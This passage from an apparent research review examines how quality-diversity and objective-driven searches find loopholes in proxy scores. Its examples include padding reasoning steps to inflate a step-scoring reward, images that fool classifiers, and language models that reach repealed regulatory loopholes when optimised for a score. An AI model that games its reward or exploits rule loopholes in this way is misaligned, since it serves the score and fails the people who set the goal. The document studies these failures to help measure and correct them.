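m/(k + m) × (u − r)

Adding five empty checks that average 0.9 to five steps that average 0.6 raises the score by 5/10 × 0.3 = 0.15, even if the final answer is now wrong. Using the lowest step score instead of the average blocks this, since extra steps can never raise the minimum. In a larger run, MAP-Elites found 44 exploits across ten cells with the average and only one with the minimum. If loopholes are counted by the number of fixes needed to close them, those ten cells contain little more than one loophole.

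The minimum worked less well on harder problems, where MAP-Elites found 41 exploits with the average and still 19 with the minimum. However, the largest gain in any cell fell from 0.23 to 0.02.

Shihab and Afrin also retrained the model on the exploits they had found. Before retraining, 8 of 54 test problems had an exploit. Retraining on the MAP-Elites archive reduced this to between 2 and 4, and retraining on exploits found by random edits, by trying every cell or by keeping only the strongest reduced it to 2. The archive's variety gave no advantage, perhaps because all 20 exploits found on the problems used for retraining relied on padding.

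### Fooling images and what counts as different

The same difficulty with counting appears on a much larger scale in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers evolved images that a neural network would classify with high confidence. One network classified handwritten digits and another sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class, MAP-Elites kept the image with the highest confidence. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns.

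They tried a direct encoding, which stores a separate value for every pixel, and an indirect encoding, which stores a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. The indirect encoding tends to produce symmetry and repetition, and Picbreeder's users had already evolved recognisable pictures with it.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
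| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even with the direct encoding, the photograph network assigned at least 99% confidence to images in 45 classes. The choice of encoding changed the median far more than a fourfold difference in generations did. This fits the idea that accessibility matters, because repeated patterns are easy to produce with the indirect encoding and very hard with the direct one.

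Nguyen and colleagues write that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results as MAP-Elites, which they used because it needed less computation. They add "data not shown", so it is unclear how many classes they tried or whether they compared the variety of the images as well as the confidence. The result is plausible because this version of MAP-Elites resembles 1,000 objective-driven searches that share their offspring. Each class has its own score, and an image evolved for one class can replace the best image in another.

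A full archive would hold 1,000 images, but it is hard to say how many different exploits they would represent. Within a run, closely related classes often had nearly the same image. One pattern fooled the network for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of toy dog. Counting images therefore counts some exploits several times. It also misses others, because separate runs found different patterns for the same class and the archive keeps only one image per class.

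Counting loopholes by the number of fixes needed to close them gives different results for the two networks. Nguyen and colleagues retrained each network with evolved images added to the training data as a new class. For the photograph network, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, which is consistent with most of the earlier images sharing one loophole. For the digit network, evolved images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

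A fix can be too broad, though. The retrained photograph network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding, so the fall in confidence may be a poor measure of how many weaknesses it originally had. A rule that rejected every tall creature would likewise remove all of Krcah's exploits, but also any tall creature that could really jump.

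### Loopholes in 32 sets of real rules

A list of loopholes that people have already closed avoids some of these problems. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built a collection of simulated rule systems called SocioHack. For 32 of these systems, they took real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed loopholes, and tested whether a language model would find those loopholes. The subjects included airline tickets, drug patents and bankruptcy.

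The model received the rules and a scoring system, and wrote a plan to score as highly as possible. It was not asked to look for loopholes. A second model identified the actions in each plan and scored the outcome. It also classified whether each plan used a loophole that one of the missing amendments had closed, and its classifications matched human judgements on 93 of 100 test pairs.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each of which produced 60 plans per set of rules. Best-of-N wrote all 60 independently. Iterated prompting used the same unchanged model, but after it found a loophole, later prompts included a new rule against it. Population search bred new plans from old ones. Reinforcement learning received the growing list of rules and also updated the model. Recall is the share of historical amendments that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of plans that matched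 an amendment.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Population search | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The population search is an ordinary objective-driven search. It picks parents in proportion to their scores, uses a language model to combine and alter them, and keeps only the highest-scoring plans. Nothing in it preserves or rewards variety, so its failure to beat best-of-N on recall is not evidence about niching or novelty.

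Iterated prompting is closer to the method that worked in NHL 26, because it bars the model from repeating itself. Yet its recall was 11 percentage points lower than independent sampling's. Reinforcement learning had the highest recall under the same kind of ban. One explanation is that barring repeats helps only if the search can learn to do something else, as the newly trained hockey agents could. A new rule might also have been broad enough to block several historical loopholes at once.

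In a smaller test that changed exploration more directly, Liu and colleagues varied the temperature during reinforcement learning on three of the rule sets. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Temperature | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 |

More randomness went with more loopholes found, but this result comes from only three rule sets, and the trend was uneven within them. For the insider trading rules, recall fell from 0.6 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.3 at 0.7.

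The ranking of methods also depends on the rules. On 20 invented rule systems with planted loopholes, population search had a recall of 52.4%, compared with 52.0% for reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues moved the same systems to fictional worlds, best-of-N had the highest recall, at 60.6%.

Recall doesn't measure how varied the plans are, because a single plan can use many loopholes. One airline plan matched nine of ten amendments by combining tricks such as booking a connecting flight and leaving at the stopover. Precision can be too low, because a plan that uses a loophole nobody has closed yet counts as a miss.

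### Software tests and difficult terrain

Software testers want varied tests because similar tests run the same code and reveal the same faults. *A Novelty Search Approach for Automatic Test Data Generation* (Boussaa, Barais and colleagues, 2015) proposed novelty search as an alternative to selecting tests by how much code they cover. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to trained agents, searching for new behaviours to find situations in which the agents fail.

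Marculescu, Feldt and Torkar (2016), in *Using exploration focused techniques to augment search-based software testing*, compared exploration with an objective-driven tool that they had already evaluated in industry. Typically, more than 80% of the tests proposed by exploration were ones that the objective-driven search hadn't covered, and exploration still produced more diverse tests when computing resources were limited. The 80% figure measures differences between tests rather than faults found, so these tests could reveal many new bugs or none.

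Robert Feldt, whose earlier aircraft brake experiment had produced solutions that exploited an overflow, later studied diversity on its own. In *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, Feldt and Poulding (2017) generated arithmetic expressions of 3 to 50 characters with 2 to 25 digits, which gives 48 × 24 = 1,152 combinations of length and digit count. Some are impossible, since an expression can't have more digits than characters. A hill-climbing search that moved towards rarely filled combinations did well, filling 651 of them in one long run. But random sampling reached similar coverage if the program kept changing the settings of its random generator. As with Shihab and Afrin's edits and Mattson and colleagues' robot swarms, comparing diversity-driven search only with objective-driven search would have made the diversity-driven search look more impressive than it was.

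Quality-diversity search can also look for weaknesses in a robot's controller. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) evolved terrains instead of robots. A terrain scored well if a simulated robot performed badly on it in a consistent way over 20 attempts. The descriptor recorded whether the robot's pelvis struck the ground and how much of its total penalty came from each kind of failure, such as stumbling, turning the wrong way or hitting the ground too hard.

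The search produced 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie and 1,129 for the four-legged ANYmal. On one of them, Cassie kept heading to one side when it crossed a narrow platform of a particular width, a fault the researchers hadn't expected. Hand-made test terrains might never have included that width.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then trained each controller further on different mixtures of terrain. The table shows how often Cassie avoided hitting its pelvis on terrains it hadn't trained on.

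| Further training | Evolved terrains | Hard random terrains |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made terrains only | 74.3% | 92.8% |
| Half hand-made, half hard random | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| Half hand-made, half evolved | 95.7% | 99.0% |

Training on evolved terrains helped most, though training on hard random terrains provided much of the same benefit. The experiment didn't include an objective-driven search for terrains, so we can't tell from it whether rewarding variety exposed more weaknesses than searching for the worst terrain would have.

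The terrain search's fitness function also has a loophole. Nothing guarantees that a robot could cross the terrains, so an impassable obstacle can score well without revealing a flaw in the controller. Some of the 930 terrains may therefore exploit this loophole rather than expose real weaknesses.

### Which measures of gaming these studies cover

Nearly all of this evidence is about the number of distinct loopholes. None of the studies measures, for both kinds of search, how often a run finds any loophole or how often its final solution is an exploit.

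| Study | Measure it bears on | Diversity-driven against objective-driven? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | Distinct loopholes | Yes, but with reinforcement learning |
| Shihab and Afrin | Distinct loopholes, and the proxy gap of the best exploit | Yes, on a grid of 25 cells |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Distinct loopholes | Only in a remark without data |
| Liu and colleagues | Distinct loopholes (recall) and the share of exploits (precision) | No |
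| Marculescu and colleagues | None directly, only the variety of tests | Yes |
| Feldt and Poulding | None directly, only the variety of tests | No |
| Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues | Distinct weaknesses of a controller | No |

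## Whether diversity-driven search reaches the extremes of the fitness score

The upper tail of a fitness score consists of the few candidates that score far above the rest. A candidate can be there because it is good, because its score overstates how good it is, or both. A search that returns its highest scorer therefore selects for scoring error as well as quality.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and somebody estimates each with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate will fall short of that estimate by 0.85 on average.

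The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. (The original paper had put the first figure at only 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

### One winner or 10,000 elites

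For an evolutionary search, we can write

score = value + error

where value is a candidate's worth by the intended goal and error is its proxy gap. Suppose the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any high score is then error.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the expected error of the highest scorer among K candidates. In this simple case it is

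(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from value, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Here h² is 1/2 and σ is √2, so the expected error is about 0.71 × κ.

| Candidates | κ | Expected error of the highest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 |
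| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.4 |

An objective-driven search that scores a million candidates and keeps the best one therefore returns a solution whose expected value and expected error are both 3.4. Searching longer is thus still worthwhile in this model, even though the score increasingly overstates the solution's value.

Now suppose MAP-Elites spreads the same million evaluations evenly over 10,000 cells. Each elite is the best of 100 candidates, so its expected error is only 1.8. But the highest scorer of the whole million is also the highest in its cell, so the archive keeps it. If a designer builds that solution, its expected error is 3.4, as before.

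The typical elite is less inflated than the objective-driven winner, but the archive contains many more inflated solutions, since the objective-driven search returns only one solution. About 3,800 of the 10,000 elites have an error above 2, and more than 500 have an error above 3.

The archive's average error is lower than the single winner's mainly because the archive keeps many solutions, not because they are varied. If the objective-driven search returned its 10,000 highest scorers, their average error would be 1.9, hardly more than the archive's 1.8. Error makes up half of the score in every case, so the typical elite has less value than the single winner as well as less error.

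Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in this model means halving every score. The adjusted scores would be right on average, but the ranking would stay the same, so the designer would still build the same solution. The designer would also need to know how much of the variation is error, which is unlikely if they haven't discovered the loophole.

### Adaptive search and unequal cells

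Evolution doesn't draw candidates independently. In the model, a score of 10 would take about a trillion independent draws, but a search that improves its candidates step by step might reach it within a million evaluations. Both kinds of search can therefore reach scores much further into the tail than the table suggests.

Diversity-driven search may not push an exploit as far as objective-driven search does. Suppose 1 in 1,000 offspring of the best exploit improves on it. An objective-driven search that always breeds from the top scorer needs about 1,000 evaluations per improvement. MAP-Elites with 10,000 filled cells picks that elite only once in 10,000 tries, so it needs about 10 million evaluations, unless elites in other cells can produce the same improvement. After the same number of evaluations, its best exploit is then less extreme. But if the score is deceptive and leads search away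 from the exploit, MAP-Elites may be the only one of the two to reach it.

Adaptive search also changes how much of a high score is error. Offspring can inherit a trick that exploits a flaw in the simulator, but not a lucky test result. If 1 mutation in 1,000 adds 0.1 to true value and 1 in 100 adds 0.1 to repeatable error, about 91% of the improvement over a long run will be error, instead of half.

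Cells don't get equal numbers of candidates either. Cully and colleagues report that a million random gaits filled only 38% of the cells in the six-legged robot's grid, and MAP-Elites filled 68% with the same number of evaluations, though an even spread would have put 64 candidates in every cell. An uneven spread lowers the typical elite's error further. If 1,000 easy cells get 900 candidates each and 9,000 hard ones get about 11 each, the average error falls from 1.8 to about 1.2, while the top scorer's expected error remains 3.4.

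The error may also be larger in some cells than in others, as in the strip of Mouret and Clune's map that contained the upright sheets. Suppose the simulator is unreliable in 100 of the 10,000 cells, so that the standard deviation of the error there is 5 instead of 1. Elites in those cells score 12.8 on average, of which 12.3 is error. The highest scorer in the map is almost certainly one of these elites, with a score of about 19.6 but a value of only 0.8.

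This is the best case for an archive. An objective-driven search returns that nearly worthless winner, while the archive also contains 9,900 elites from reliable cells, the best of which has an expected value of 3.4. The designer must still work out which cells to distrust, but a block of cells scoring near 13, surrounded by cells scoring near 3.5, is a strong hint.

### Heavy tails

With normally distributed errors, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires high value as well. This isn't true of heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

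Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. They assumed that value and error are independent. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a much lighter tail, the average eventually falls back to that of the whole population.

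For example, suppose value is still normally distributed, but error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². The table compares the two kinds of error.

| | Highest scorer of 1,000,000 | Highest scorer of 100, as in one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error: typical error | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Normal error: average value | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Heavy-tailed error: typical error | 1,200 | 12 |
| Heavy-tailed error: average value | 0.0 | 0.3 |

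The typical elite is again much less extreme than the single winner, by a factor of 100. But its score now also consists almost entirely of error, so dividing the search into cells no longer preserves many good solutions. About 100 of the million candidates have an error above 100, and the archive keeps almost all of them as elites because hardly any other candidates in their cells can score higher.

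Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good result if the error depends on value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value follows a standard normal distribution and only mediocre candidates, with values between −1 and 1, have any error. This error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, because an error of 6 is far more common than a value of 6. Evolved creatures could have a similar problem if the simulator modeled good jumpers accurately but ordinary bodies poorly.

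Whether real errors are heavy-tailed probably depends on the score. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, including those one model gave to 16,000 answers from a language model. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also found only modest rewards. But samples of this size would probably miss very rare exploits.

Scores in simulators and games seem more likely to have heavy tails, because a single bug can multiply the score, as one did in Q\*bert. A score with a fixed maximum, such as GenProg's count of passed tests, can't have a heavy tail. Designers can cap other scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as profits from trading shares are.

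### Does novelty search sample behaviour uniformly?

Novelty search ignores the score, so it doesn't select for error within a cell. If we sorted its candidates into the same 10,000 cells and picked one at random from each, the average error of those picks in the original model would be zero, compared with 1.8 for elites. The highest-scoring candidate of the whole run would still have an expected error of 3.4.

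This assumes that novelty search draws candidates from the same mixture of genomes as random sampling. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that in the long run it behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. A program can't sample that space directly, because it can only choose a genome and then run it to determine its behaviour. But the search breeds from candidates in sparse regions, and their offspring gradually fill those regions until all regions offer equal novelty. Doncieux and colleagues checked their model against a classic novelty search experiment.

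This works only if offspring usually behave like their parents, since otherwise breeding in a sparse region won't fill it. Chains of mutations must also be able to reach every region. The space must have limits too, because in a maze without outer walls the search can keep finding new places outside and never spread evenly.

Finally, the search needs an archive of past behaviours. *BR-NS* (2021) cites evidence that an archive makes coverage more uniform, and warns that novelty search can cycle through behaviours without one. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) adds some support for the long-run claim. Long after the search had reached the limits of the behaviour space, it was still producing candidates whose mutations led to a wide and even range of behaviours.

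If a novelty search covers the behaviour space evenly, the number of candidates that use a glitch depends on how much of that space the glitch occupies, not on how many genomes trigger it. Suppose 1 in 10 million random genomes makes the simulator fling the robot away, but flung robots can land in 5% of the cells. A million random genomes have only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers the glitch. Once a novelty search has found the glitch and covered the space evenly, about 50,000 of its million candidates will be flung robots, some of which may have enormous scores.

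Uniform coverage can also miss a glitch that random sampling would find. Suppose 20% of random genomes produce robots that barely move, all in the same cell, and 1 in 10,000 of these robots exploits an error in how the simulator measures energy use. A million random genomes would produce about 200,000 robots in that cell, about 20 of which would exploit the error. Uniform coverage puts 100 candidates there, so it has about a 1% chance of finding an exploit.

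Uniform coverage therefore favours glitches that produce many unusual behaviours over those hidden among common ones, regardless of how much each glitch raises the score. But if distance travelled is both the score and part of the descriptor, the largest errors are at the edge of the behaviour space, where novelty search spends far more of its time than random sampling does.

### Lucky elites

The same theory applies when the error is pure luck, such as a noisy sensor or a fortunate starting position. MAP-Elites normally tests each candidate once and keeps each elite until another candidate scores higher, so lucky results accumulate. Suppose 100 candidates in a cell have a true score of 10 and their measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The elite will have a recorded score of about 12.5. A new candidate with a true score of 11 is better, but it has only about a 7% chance of replacing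 that elite.

Luck can also put a solution in the wrong cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor registers only three. This robot would replace slower ones that really walk on three legs, and the archive would lose the three-legged gait that the cell is supposed to hold.

Researchers measure the damage by building a corrected archive. They test every elite many times, estimate its true score and behaviour, and place it in an empty grid by those estimates. Some elites move into cells that already have a better one, so the corrected archive usually has fewer solutions and lower scores. In the million-evaluation model, if all of the error were luck, retesting would halve the archive's total score.

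Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added noise to scores and descriptors on three tasks. Fewer than 20% of the elites from ordinary MAP-Elites were in the right cell. This figure depends heavily on how fine the grid is. If the noise in each of two dimensions has a standard deviation equal to the width of a cell, only about 14% of candidates land in the right cell even without selection.

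Selection makes the problem worse, though. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compared several algorithms on four tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Ordinary MAP-Elites consistently had the largest gap between recorded and corrected scores. On a two-legged walking task, its corrected archive was worse than one filled with randomly generated controllers. MAP-Elites repeatedly tests similar solutions until one gets a lucky score, whereas the random method tries something new each time.

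They also point out that MAP-Elites favours solutions whose behaviour varies from test to test, because these can turn up in many cells. An unreliable controller can fill a cell that is hard to reach and stay there for lack of competition.

The top scorer's recorded score also drops when it is retested. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) tested elites 50 times each on four walking tasks with random starting positions. With PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses reinforcement learning to guide some of its mutations, the best recorded score fell by less than 20% on every task and by less than 5% on two. The drop was significantly larger with ordinary MAP-Elites. Both algorithms fill their archives by the same rules, so the difference probably arises because PGA-MAP-Elites' mutations lead to more reliable controllers.

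### Retesting and fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to test every candidate several times before it can enter the archive. This uses up evaluations on poor candidates, and Flageat and Cully found in 2023 that it also seemed to limit exploration. A robot that is only beginning to walk may do so unreliably, and repeated testing tends to exclude it before it can produce descendants that might walk well. With the smallest budget, this method did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites.

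Other methods let unreliable solutions in and question them later.

| Method | How it works | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-Grid | Each cell holds many solutions, and a newcomer to a full cell replaces one at random | About 20% of cells misjudged in 2020; best on three of four tasks in 2023; very poor top scorers in the 2022 tests |
| Archive-sampling | Retests the whole archive in every generation | Among the best on the hardest task in 2023, but unusable if the archive is larger than the budget per generation |
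| Extract-ME | Spends 25% of evaluations on retesting elites and keeps up to eight solutions per cell | Matched the best method on each task in 2025 and beat all the others on the hardest |

Extract-ME randomly picks elites to retest, with a preference for the highest-ranked in each cell. It removes them from the archive, tests them again and puts them back wherever their updated averages belong. If an elite moves to another cell, the next-best solution in its old cell replaces it. When Flageat, Huber and colleagues added this procedure to PGA-MAP-Elites, they used 32 of every 128 evaluations for retests. The corrected archives improved on all three tasks, although the search generated a quarter fewer new candidates.

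Even with accurate averages, it can be unclear which solution to keep, because high performance and consistent behaviour can conflict. For example, a robot with a fast gait may fall more often than one with a slow gait. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict and proposes algorithms that let the designer choose the balance in advance.

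Retesting removes only the error due to luck. If luck and a repeatable loophole contribute equally to the error variance in the model, retesting lowers an elite's expected error only from 1.8 to about 0.9.

Hu and Tang's experiments illustrate the difference, although they used language models to improve instructions rather than quality-diversity search. Their programs scored each new instruction on a fixed set of questions and kept it if it scored higher. An instruction that happened to suit those questions would do well on them again, so only new questions could reveal the error. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

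Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction didn't improve the final results. But scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used removed the average bias in the reported improvement and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

An inflated score doesn't always mean a worse solution, because quick, noisy tests leave more of the budget for search. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports that candidates tested on a random part of the test set were close in quality to those tested on all of it. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, which evolves a pool of instructions and returns the one with the best score. On a question-classification task, with 1,000 evaluations and 16 test questions, GEPA reported an improvement of 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. With more than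 twice as many evaluations, the real improvement was 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256.
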